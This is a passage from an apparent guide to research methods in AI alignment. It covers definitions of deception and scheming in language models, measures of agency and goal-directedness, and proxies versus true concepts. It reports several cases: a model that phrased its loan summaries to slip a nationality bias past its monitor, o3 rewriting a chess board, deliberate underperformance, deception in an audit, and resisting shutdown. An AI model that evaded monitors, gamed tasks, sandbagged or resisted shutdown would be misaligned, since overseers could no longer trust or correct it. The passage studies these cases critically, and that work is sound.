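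One of their examples is a model that summarizes loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It could have been hiding something from the monitor, or it could have acquired a reflex for describing some people harshly. The functional definition is fairly easy to apply here, but applying the intentional one requires more evidence.

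### Actors and mistaken identities

Many tests put the model in a story. In one item from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret agent guarding documents beneath the White House. The president asks about a breach that the agent has a reason to hide. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a scene in which the agent snaps to attention, holds the president's gaze and swears that everything is secure. Under MASK's rules, this answer would count as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, just as an actor who plays a liar isn't trying to fool the audience.

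They found some support for this reading. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, and it almost always dropped the character when told to stop role-playing. The question and the instruction may have drawn attention to the fiction, so the results don't establish how the model interpreted the situation when it first answered.

Park and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that a system that adopts a deceptive role can do harm whether or not it "really" believes anything. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit also allows the objective to come from outside the model, so a model that follows a fraudster's script in a conversation with a real customer could still be deceitful. The MASK case is different because there is no real president to mislead.

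Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up that identity. A tester who assumes that Gemini still believes it is Gemini would record its claim to be Qwen as a lie, but the claim is an honest mistake if the prompt has changed Gemini's belief about itself.

Testers could instead drop intention and look only for statements the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues think this would make examples easier to collect, but testers would still have to establish what the model believes. It would also include cases that hardly count as deception. For example, when a user who claimed to be building a biological weapon asked Gemma, a smaller Google model, for a one-letter answer, Gemma often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing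 the user's plan.

### Controls for scheming

Researchers use "scheming" to mean the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute accept that this is a definition, but argue that the field has no clear theory of what would count as evidence of scheming. They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Early reports of those attempts relied on impressive anecdotes. Herb Terrace then recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

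They find similar gaps in studies of scheming:

- In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which they accept as evidence of hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these may just be bad moves.
- In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the model had instructions to answer dangerous questions wrongly. Its wrong answers may show only that it follows instructions.
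- In another study, a model wrote favourable comments about its company's electric vehicles and later didn't mention this when an audit asked about unethical requests. The researchers called this spontaneous deception, but the model may not have considered the request unethical.

Summerfield and colleagues also suggest testing the same conflict of instructions with a harmless story. The tester tells a model to recommend one dessert, then tells it that another is better. If the model wavers as much as one given conflicting instructions about shutdown, then wavering about shutdown is weak evidence of a wish to survive. None of this shows that models don't scheme, and Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

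### Newer benchmarks

Some later tests try to measure the parts of the definition. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires both a deliberate attempt and a belief that the model considers false. According to Shkolnikov's description, the test asks the model whether one person can contact another through a chain of links. It treats a difference in error rates between complete and broken chains as a sign of intention, and compares the model's answer with its later answer to a simpler question. But a habit of saying "yes" would also make the error rates differ, and a model may get the simpler question right only because it is simpler.

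*DecepEval* (2026) includes the sort of control that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Its 1,532 test items come in neutral versions and in versions that add pressure, incentive, opportunity or conflict. These additions increased deception across the nine models tested, including some that rarely deceived in the neutral versions, whereas a coin-tossing system would not respond to them. The increase doesn't show whether a model was acting on what its listener believed or responding to a cue to play a dishonest employee.

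*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, concedes that its working definition may miss interpretations of deception that require subjective intent. Its automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 92% of active deception cases and 96% of passive deception cases. This means that the judge applies the rules much as people do, but the rules may still fit the concept of deception badly. Benchmarks for other concepts also have problems with definitions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half relied on contested definitions or none.

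*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) proposes a reporting form that records whether a benchmark varies the incentives to deceive. A mentor could ask for one more variation, in which the listener already knows the truth. A deceiver has little to gain by lying to that listener, so a model that still makes the same false statement is more likely to be mistaken, reciting or playing a part. As with C-4, the sentence telling the model what the listener knows could have a second effect, because it also reminds the model of the fact. The mentee would therefore need a third version in which the model gets the same reminder but the listener doesn't know the truth.

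## Measuring agency and goal-directedness in simulated and trained systems

Controls like these require an experimenter who can change what a system or its listener knows. Someone who can only watch has to judge the system by its behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) wrote a program that uses an object's movements around a grid to calculate the probability that the object is pursuing a goal.

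### Watching a triangle

The object is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. The program compares two explanations of its path. A "device" reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four possible last moves there are 24 situations, and so 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) tables that assign a move to each. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route and makes occasional mistakes. Both explanations start with a probability of one half. After the program has seen the path,

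P(agent | path) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the path if the triangle is an agent, averaged over the balloons and error rates, and D is the probability if it is a device.

Because A and D are tiny, the table gives their natural logarithms without the minus sign. Lower scores are better. A score of 11.31 means a probability of about 1 in 82,000.

| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
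|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

The first four verdicts match what most people would expect. For the magenta balloon, the gap of 6.85 means the agent explanation is about 940 times as probable as the other explanation.

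The result for random moves is stranger, because a triangle that moves at random isn't following a table of reactions. The program has to choose between two explanations that both fit poorly. A model that gave each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, better than either. The 0.92 therefore means only that the device explanation fit better than the other one.

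On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation scored 64.49 and an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.14. Lower scores are better, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score improved to 30.30, and the same moves looked like an agent's. The result therefore depended on the observer's decision to allow goal changes. That decision is reasonable, since people change their minds, and it made little difference to the other paths.

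They also discuss a general version that penalizes long and slow programs. This version doesn't penalize agents for their planning, so everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by penalizing agents' goals more heavily, for example by counting each goal's length twice, though the theory doesn't require the factor to be two.

### Changing the maze

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, and the method could mistake it for an agent that wants to stop the water. They define an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't qualify because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

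Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. A mouse that wants cheese switches to the left. It also switches if the ice gets so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side. If the experimenter then makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. Its position mattered to it only as a means.

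Suppose developers train a neural network in this maze until it always goes right, and then stop training it. If someone moves the cheese, the network still goes right, so by the definition it is not an agent. The training process is an agent, because training in the changed maze would have produced a network that goes left. The same reasoning applies to thermostats. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat behaves as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues accept these conclusions and think they reveal the important fact that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

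The verdict is less helpful to someone deciding whether to deploy the network. A bottle cap also counts as an agent if we include its designers, because they would have made it wider for a wider bottle. Retraining could change both a network that plans and one that has memorized its moves, so including the training process doesn't tell them apart.

It is also unclear whether a network adapts if it sees which side the cheese is on and goes there. Its actions change although its parameters are frozen. The answer depends on whether the experimenter treats the cheese's position as something the network observes or as part of how its actions affect the world. The same question arises for a language model that reads in its instructions that a button now does something else. Abel and colleagues cite a theorem that any policy can count as adaptive or as fixed, depending on which changes in behaviour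 one considers meaningful.

The definition exposed a mistake in an earlier analysis by Tom Everitt, who also worked on *Discovering Agents*, and others. They had studied a system that recommends content and is rewarded for the clicks a model of the user predicts, not for actual clicks, and concluded that it had no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues asked what would happen if people reacted differently to recommendations. Developers commonly build such user models from past clicks, so the predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. The definition therefore counts the system as influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. The original diagram was ambiguous about which kind of user model it described.

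The proof that the procedure identifies agents correctly assumes, among other things, that every agent chooses the best policy in every situation. It also excludes some cases with shared goals. When a human and a robot have the same goal, the procedure classifies all their decisions as belonging to one agent.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott, another contributor to *Discovering Agents*, later wrote *Measuring Goal-Directedness* with three colleagues. The paper measures how goal-directed a system is, instead of giving a yes or no. It does this by comparing how well we can predict the system by assuming that it pursues a utility function U with how well we can predict it by guessing at random.

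A clumsy mouse can still want cheese, so the prediction can't assume perfect play. For each level of success that is possible, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, which gives the method its name.) The score of an observed policy π is

MEG(π) = max over m of E_π[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/k) ) ].

Here m is one of these most-random policies, d is a decision, s is what the system observes before making it, and k is the number of options. The sum is over all decisions, and E_π is the average over what the observed system does.

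Suppose a mouse can smell whether the cheese is to the left or right, each equally likely, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The policy m that predicts it best also does so 80% of the time, and the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. One that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases.

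Multiplying the utility function by a constant provably doesn't change the score, and a system that can't influence the utility function provably scores 0. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so scores from a large maze and a small maze aren't directly comparable.

A mentor can test the measure with a mouse that always turns left. The mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69 if the cheese is always on the left, and also if it is always on the right, because the mouse then avoids cheese perfectly. If the side varies at random, it scores 0. The mouse does the same thing in all three mazes, so the score describes it only in relation to the mazes the experimenter chose. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a more extreme case, in which two almost identical policies get very different scores because their first moves differ and take them to different places.

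The rock in the pipe is a problem here too. Suppose the rock could have been any of ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe. If we treat its size as a decision and blocking the pipe as its goal, the rock scores ln 10 ≈ 2.30, as much as a mouse that always picks the one tunnel in ten that leads to cheese. The obvious answer is that a rock's size isn't a decision, but whoever applies the formula has to make that judgment.

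MacDermott and colleagues also had to address Shah's construction. If utility functions can depend on a system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score for some function. They therefore recommend measuring goals over other variables, such as positions in the maze. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring a language model's goals over the text it writes.

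### Walking near a cliff

Their experiments used a simulated 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row. A walker starts at the top left and has to reach the top right, while wind sometimes blows it one square towards the cliff. In one experiment, they extended the goal from one square to four. For each version, they scored the best policy for the actual reward, then searched for the utility function that gave it the highest score.

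| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Highest score the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Scores for the actual reward mostly fell as the goal got larger. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. The other scores stayed high because the walker always headed for the nearest goal squares. A goal made up of only those squares predicts its path better than the reward its policy maximizes, so an observer who took the highest-scoring goal to be the real one would be wrong.

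In the top row, the search found a score of 34.3, but the actual reward scores 37.8. If the search could represent that reward, it missed at least one better answer. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method gives only a lower bound, which matters if someone wants to declare a system safe because of a low score.

In another experiment, they made the walker choose at random 10% of the time. Its score for the actual reward was only 2.4, although people would say that someone who stumbles on one step in ten is still trying to get home. The score was probably low because the most-random policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this walker was as likely to stumble beside the cliff as anywhere else. The search still found a utility function with a score of 26.1. So the measure depends on an assumption about which mistakes are likely. Orseau and colleagues instead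 assumed that all wrong moves are equally likely.

### Black holes and second mice

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, challenge the measure with cases in which random behaviour is as good as any other. Besides the mouse with no cheese and the stone that craves cheese, they describe a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They think that whether this mouse wants the black hole may depend on what it means to "affect" a utility function.

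The formula, however, gives any mouse a score of ln ½ − ln ½ = 0, because every policy leads to the same expected utility and the most random policy is therefore a coin toss. The mouse without cheese scores 0 for the same reason, and so does the stone, which has only one option. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest possible score in such cases, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is not a problem if a score of 0 means there is no evidence of a goal.

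Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. It may want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. We could tell some of these goals apart by changing the maze, but there is always a more detailed goal that fits everything the mouse has done so far. This happened with the walker near the cliff, where a goal narrower than its reward fitted its path better than the reward did.

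They also describe a case that the causal diagrams behind the measure can't handle. Two mice smell the same cheese and move at the same time, each taking the other's decision into account. The diagram then contains a loop, so we can't calculate the probabilities one variable at a time. Game theory offers ways around this, but the work grows exponentially with the number of moves. If each mouse makes ten left-or-right moves, there are 1,024 sequences for one mouse and over a million pairs for both, before considering how each would respond to the other. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese must also work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. An experimenter can avoid these problems by treating the second mouse as part of the maze, but that assumes the second mouse won't respond to the first.

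Inspecting a system's parameters may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different parameters can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence about agents, since a network that sorts points into two groups doesn't pursue anything. They also concede that the failure could be due to the kind of classifier they used.

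They conclude that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness. A score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They would rather observe AI systems interacting in realistic simulations, although they recognize that a simulation may not resemble the conditions in which the systems are later used.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* already contained part of a reply. In it, MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a system can have a goal that nobody thought to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such scores as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. It is still disputed whether there is a fact about the system's goal that the score could be evidence of.

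### Dependence on the observer

All of these measures need someone to choose the boundary, the variables or the prior probabilities. Abel and colleagues think this is unavoidable. One of their examples, from the physicist Niels Bohr, is a stick that may be part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

A measurement can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but physicists can convert one result into the other. Abel and colleagues offer no such conversion for agency, but they don't go as far as claiming that every verdict is up to the observer. On whether a system is the source of its own actions, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers in some cases.

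A mentee can therefore measure the same system under several reasonable frames and report which conclusions change. Allowing agents to switch goals reversed the conclusion about one of the triangle's paths but hardly affected the others. The claim that a circling triangle is a device is thus safer than the claim about the triangle that changed direction.

### Ability and effort in language models

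Behavioural scores can also mislead when applied to language models, because a goal-directed model may still fail at a task if it lacks the necessary abilities. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has. They test the separate abilities that a task requires, calculate how well the model would do if it used them fully, and compare this with its actual performance.

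In an invented example, model A can complete 90% of the tasks but completes 60%, while model B can complete 50% and completes all of those. A completes more tasks, but B is more goal-directed by this definition because it uses a larger share of its abilities. When Everitt and colleagues tested leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, most were not fully goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could in theory deal with cases like the stone, since the best a stone can do is nothing.

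The approach separates effort from ability only if the separate tests capture all the ability involved. Combining several steps may be a skill of its own, and a model that lacks it would look unwilling. The tests also assume that the model tries its best on them. If it underperformed, its expected result would be too low and it would appear more goal-directed than it is. The approach also measures pursuit of only the goal in the instructions, so a model determinedly pursuing a different goal could get a low score.

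*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also begins with ordinary tests of capability. The researchers then changed the agent's environments in controlled ways. Changes that left a task equally hard, as mirroring a maze would, had little effect on the agent, but task difficulty and irrelevant cues that resembled goals did affect it. The agent also coped well with goals that were steps towards other goals.

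The response to difficulty suggests that a score based on behaviour alone still partly measures competence. The response to irrelevant cues is better evidence about goals, because the agent could do the task without those cues. However, the agent may have the intended goal and get distracted, or it may have learned a slightly different goal that includes the lookalikes. One could test this by placing a lookalike and the real goal at equal distances from the agent and seeing which it prefers.

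The researchers also tested whether they could read information about the goal from the agent's internal activity, before and after it reasoned about what to do. This can show that the information is there, but not that the agent acts on it. Showing that would require altering the information and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions of Orseau, Kenton and MacDermott and their colleagues give sensible results in many simple cases, but they give different results for a trained network, such as the one in AlphaGo that plays well without search. Orseau and colleagues use it as an example of a system that is natural to describe in terms of goals, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its parameters. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the same network is generally not an agent once training has stopped.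 MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give it a high score if its moves are easy to predict from the goal of winning.

Intuition can't settle this the way it settled the case of the circling triangle. People learned to recognize goals by watching animals and other people, whose learning doesn't stop on a particular day. Each of these definitions handles mice well, so agreement about mice gives no reason to prefer one of them for trained networks.

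The adjustments that produced the agreement also call for caution. Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of goal because people change their minds, and MacDermott and colleagues left a system's own actions out of the calculation because otherwise every predictable system would get the maximum score. Both groups knew which answer was sensible. Nobody knows this beforehand for an unfamiliar AI system, so a low score could mean that the system has no goal or that its goal concerns something nobody measured.

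## Telling a captured concept from a formalized proxy

After a mentee's formula passes the bottle cap and trivial utility function tests and meets a list of requirements, the mentee still has to find out whether it captures the concept or only a proxy.

### True names

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth explains what he is looking for and tells a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones, and when they rewarded total weight, it made nails like lumps of steel. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a proxy stops being a good one once it is optimized for.

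Wentworth argues that some formulas are more than imperfect proxies, though many people conclude that none are, and gives an example from secure electronics. Engineers worry that a device is leaking its internal signals by radio, so they design it to have zero correlation between the radio signal and the internal ones. A clever adversary still recovers some information by using fourth-order statistics. If the engineers had ensured zero mutual information instead, the adversary could have recovered nothing from the radio signal. Wentworth calls a formulation that holds up in this way a true name.

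A small invented case shows the difference. The secret X is −1, 0 or 1, each with probability ⅓, and the radio signal is Y = X². The two have zero correlation, because

E[XY] − E[X] × E[Y] = 0 − 0 × ⅔ = 0.

Without the signal, an adversary guesses the secret correctly a third of the time. With it, the adversary knows that X is 0 whenever Y is 0, and otherwise chooses between −1 and 1, so the guess is right with probability ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔. Mutual information detects this leak. Its formula is

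I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

which here comes to about 0.92 bits. When it is zero, every value of X is exactly as probable after someone sees Y as it was before.

One reader found a gap even in this example. Suppose the secret is a single bit, the device's electricity use is another, random bit, and the radio signal is 1 whenever the two differ. Neither the radio signal nor the electricity use has any mutual information with the secret on its own, but someone who observes both knows the secret exactly. The engineers were right to use mutual information, but they needed it to be zero between the secret and everything the adversary can observe, taken together.

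Wentworth's other examples come from physics. Force, pressure, temperature and charge were all once vague intuitions. Someone trying to define force in 1665 could have measured it by how far a spring stretches, but would have needed a reason to expect that measure to work for other pushes and pulls. He thinks a main reason to trust today's definition is that force equals mass times acceleration in a vast range of experiments. For mathematical concepts such as probability, trust rests mostly on proofs. His "acid test" for a true name is to show, by proof and by experiment, that systems that satisfy it also have the other properties people expect of the concept.

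### Carnap's criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set a standard for explications in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should have exact rules of use and be fruitful, meaning that people can state many general laws or theorems with it. It should also be as simple as the other criteria allow.

Carnap didn't require a new concept to closely resemble the one it replaces. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which included whales, with a narrower one because the animals in the narrower group have much more in common. By this standard, a definition's odd verdicts are acceptable if the definition is fruitful.

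But a proxy can meet all four of Carnap's criteria. Zero correlation agrees with "no leak" in many ordinary cases, has an exact formula, supports a large body of statistical theory and is simpler than mutual information. Carnap had scientific concepts in mind, and in science nobody is searching for the cases in which a definition fails, whereas an AI system that optimizes for a formula is in effect searching for them.

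### Small errors everywhere, large errors somewhere

A reader, TLW, objected that zero mutual information is unattainable because gravity alone makes any two objects slightly dependent on each other. Engineers also couldn't confirm zero mutual information from data. If two independent fair coins are each flipped three times, both may land heads, heads, tails, and the mutual information estimated from that sample would be 0.92 bits even though the true value is zero.

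Wentworth replied that problems of this kind "are about generalization, not approximation", and gave a short argument. Suppose a proxy û is always within ε of the true utility u. Let a be the option with the highest û, and b the option with the highest u. Then

u(a) ≥ û(a) − ε ≥ û(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because a maximizes û. Someone who maximizes the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε, however hard they optimize.

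The nail factory shows what happens without such a limit. Suppose a nail's value rises by 1 for each gram up to 10 g and falls by 1 for each gram after that. The planners can reward either weight or an inspector's estimate of the nail's value that is never wrong by more than 3.

| Weight of nail | True value | Weight as proxy | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 g | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 g | 6 | 6 | 9 |
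| 10 g | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 20 g | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 g | −80 | 100 | −78 |
| 1,000 g | −980 | 1,000 | −982 |

Maximizing the rough estimate produces 6 g nails and a loss of 4, which is within the limit of 6. Maximizing weight produces the heaviest lump the factory can make. The loss is 990 at 1,000 g and keeps growing as the lump gets heavier. Yet planners who had only seen nails of up to 10 g would choose weight over the rough estimate, because weight had been exactly right every time.

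So a mentee should worry less about a formula that is slightly wrong everywhere than about one that is perfect on a narrow range of examples. The bound can't certify a proxy, though, because it requires a limit on the error for every option, including those nobody has examined, and whether that limit holds is usually in doubt. The bound also applies only to quantities. A yes-or-no definition can't be slightly wrong about a case, so the mentee has to ask how much harm a wrong answer would do.

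TLW wasn't satisfied, because a finite sample doesn't guarantee even an approximate value of mutual information. Wentworth answered that engineers can design for near-zero mutual information without being able to compute it in general, just as programmers avoid infinite loops although no program can detect all of them. TLW thought the comparison failed because programmers can read their code, while engineers have only samples of how a physical device behaves.

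Another reader noted that if the engineers know which signals leave the device, a true name lets them rule out every way of exploiting those signals at once. But a proof about the radio signal won't protect them if they have overlooked another signal, such as the device's vibrations. Proofs about agents have the same limit when the model omits something that real agents can do.

### What the formula leaves out

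Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) examines when maximizing a proxy does harm. It uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy depends on only some of the features that matter, and limited resources mean that increasing one feature eventually reduces another. In this model, maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value.

In Neth's example, the features are happiness, x, and beauty, y. The true value is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit them to

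2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best state has x = y = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. A planner who can measure only happiness ends up with x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is a clear loss if the world started at x = y = 3, with a total of 6, but a small improvement if it started at x = y = 2, with a total of 4.

Leaving a feature out of the proxy is therefore not always harmful. Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, under which the omission eventually does harm. Some feature the proxy ignores must be above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum must be worse than the present one. The start at 3 meets this condition, but the start at 2 doesn't.

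A mentee can apply this to the one-second shutdown rule for corrigibility, which ignores whether people can reach the button. They can reach it now, and a world where they couldn't would be worse, however quickly the system would power down. If keeping the button within reach lowers the system's score on the rule at all, a system that maximizes that score will eventually stop keeping it there.

The result concerns the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm begins. The basic model also leaves out some proxies, such as one that includes all the right features but gives them the wrong weights. Neth considers the remedy of stopping as soon as things get worse. For that to work, people have to notice, and an AI system has to let them switch it off. A developer using a proxy for corrigibility would therefore be relying on the system to allow shutdown, a property the proxy might have missed.

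### Concepts that may have no true name

Wentworth first described a true name as a "sufficiently precise" formulation, then changed the word to "robust" after a reader objected that precision isn't what matters. The reader thought robustness was only a consequence of having the right formulation. Saying that a heavy object is robust against being pushed doesn't explain inertia. Wentworth largely agreed, though he thought robustness might be a sufficient condition. The distinction matters because a mentee who knows only that a formula has survived many attacks can't say why it survived or predict which attack will succeed.

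Another reader asked why useful true names should exist at all. The reader's examples included crabs and ghosts, though the reader admitted that most of the examples were bad. Someone replied that nearly every concept looks messy at first. Newton's early notes on optics were mostly a list of things he had noticed, and mathematicians eventually found an exact treatment even of randomness, using description length.

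The same sceptic warned that a clean formulation may describe something nobody needs, a problem more likely to catch a mentee. The example was tiling agents. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) studies agents that act on proofs and can approve building successors similar to themselves. This is difficult because results related to Gödel's theorem limit what a reasoner can prove about an equally strong reasoner, but Fallenstein and Soares showed that certain agents can do it in suitable environments. The sceptic accepted this as a true name for agents that build successors, but didn't care whether agents could rigorously prove things about their successors. A developer would presumably settle for a successor that is very probably safe. One researcher has since lost interest in the proof-based approach to tiling, partly because results about probabilities seem strong enough.

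Human values are the hardest case. One reader expected even a method for identifying them to be messy, because people can't neatly separate their real values from their biases. Wentworth returned to the example of nails. What makes a nail valuable is complicated, but competitive markets and reputations reliably produce good nails, and both have clean mathematical descriptions. One objection was that markets work only under certain conditions, such as when factory owners aren't clever enough to get around them. Wentworth sees it as an advantage that the mathematics shows where those limits are.

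Another reader objects that people's preferences conflict and give no clear answer in unfamiliar situations, so someone has to decide what an AI system should do about that. Markets don't resolve this objection. If the system aims for whatever people will approve of afterwards, it has a reason to brainwash them. Steven Byrnes's doubts about defining manipulation lead to the same difficulty.

Wentworth would count it as evidence that a concept has no clean formulation if many capable people with strong incentives had looked for one and failed. He also thinks that so few people have the necessary skill that the failures so far show little. Both may be true, but together they make his optimism very hard to refute at present.

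### Confirmation without experiments

Wentworth's acid test calls for experiments as well as proofs, but Alex Altair of Dovetail doesn't run any experiments. Altair explains in *Agent foundations* (2025) that powerful agents don't exist yet, and that creating one to study would be far too dangerous. In August 2025, Altair thought that existing AI models didn't display the relevant phenomenon, a judgement that would need revisiting as AI agents become more capable. Altair thinks researchers lack understanding rather than data, because they have spent their whole lives among other kinds of agents.

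Altair compares the work with computability theory. Once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to engineer, they could make progress without checking against reality. They designed programming languages that could express any computation before building computers that could run any computation, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building quantum computers.

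Altair constantly worries about whether the assumptions match reality while formulating conjectures, but would wait until a theory made strong claims before looking for concrete applications to confirm it. After more than three years, Altair didn't have such a theory and wouldn't have been surprised to need a few more years.

An anonymous critic replied that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Computation may be unusual in having such a clean definition. The critic also argued that a researcher who can't think of a relevant experiment has no way to discover that a theory is wrong. Altair called this an exaggeration, since running no experiments now doesn't rule out checking the theory against reality later.

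Mateusz Bagiński, another reader, was partly persuaded but suggested that agents might be more like complex systems in biology, where researchers can prove some neat results but also have to observe and simulate. For example, they started from Kleiber's law, a surprising regularity in animals, and later derived it from the way bodies distribute resources.

Altair wrote, without much confidence, that Alan Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. A reader, gjm, doubted this, and another recalled from a biography that Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics. If the readers are right, Turing's success still shows that a definition can capture a concept without experiments, but it doesn't give Altair an example of someone who set out to do so for a practical purpose.

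Experiments might not settle the matter either. Wentworth and others study natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. Critics complained that this research seemed no closer to a major empirical test than two years earlier. *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions* contains the reply that the unresolved details are exactly the ones where it is hard to tell "whether we're measuring the right thing".

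### Questions to ask without a mentor

A mentee can look for signs of a proxy alone, although a definition may pass any of these checks for the wrong reason.

One way to test a definition is to see whether it decides cases that weren't used to build it. Before starting, the mentee can write down ten cases, set five aside, and return to them once the formula is fixed. The reserved cases will often be too similar to the others to expose a bad proxy. For example, planners who held back every second nail between 2 g and 10 g would still have approved weight as a measure. Wentworth's wiggle check leads to stranger cases, but intuitions about those may be less reliable.

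A mentor can test a definition by checking whether it yields results that nobody built into it. Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency did this when it exposed a mistake in an earlier analysis of a recommender system. Nayebi's sub-agents, by contrast, obey shutdown commands because his model defines them that way. The mentee should therefore trace each result back through the proof to see where it came from. A result that nobody built in can also count against the definition. *Definitions Definitions Do We Need Them* (2010) calls a number p a "special prime" if p, p + 2 and p + 4 are all prime. One of these three numbers is always divisible by 3, so the only special prime is 3 (with 5 and 7), which shows that the definition isn't worth having.

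It is also a good sign when independent approaches produce the same definition. Turing's machines look nothing like Alonzo Church's system of functions, but both can compute exactly the same things, which is one of the best reasons to think that they capture computation. A mentee might try to define goals once from behaviour and once from internal structure. Agreement counts for less if both attempts began with the same few forum posts. Even when the attempts are independent, agreement shows only that a concept is natural, not that it is the one the mentee wanted. For example, Alex Flint independently arrived at the attractor definition, but it still included the ball in the bowl.

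Next, the mentee can check whether the definition works in the argument that made someone want it. For example, the argument that goal-directed systems resist shutdown fails if thermostats count as goal-directed. It is also easy to make the argument circular without noticing, for instance by defining "goal-directed" as "tends to resist being switched off". If the argument fails under every reasonable definition, the argument itself may be wrong, as Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to conclude.

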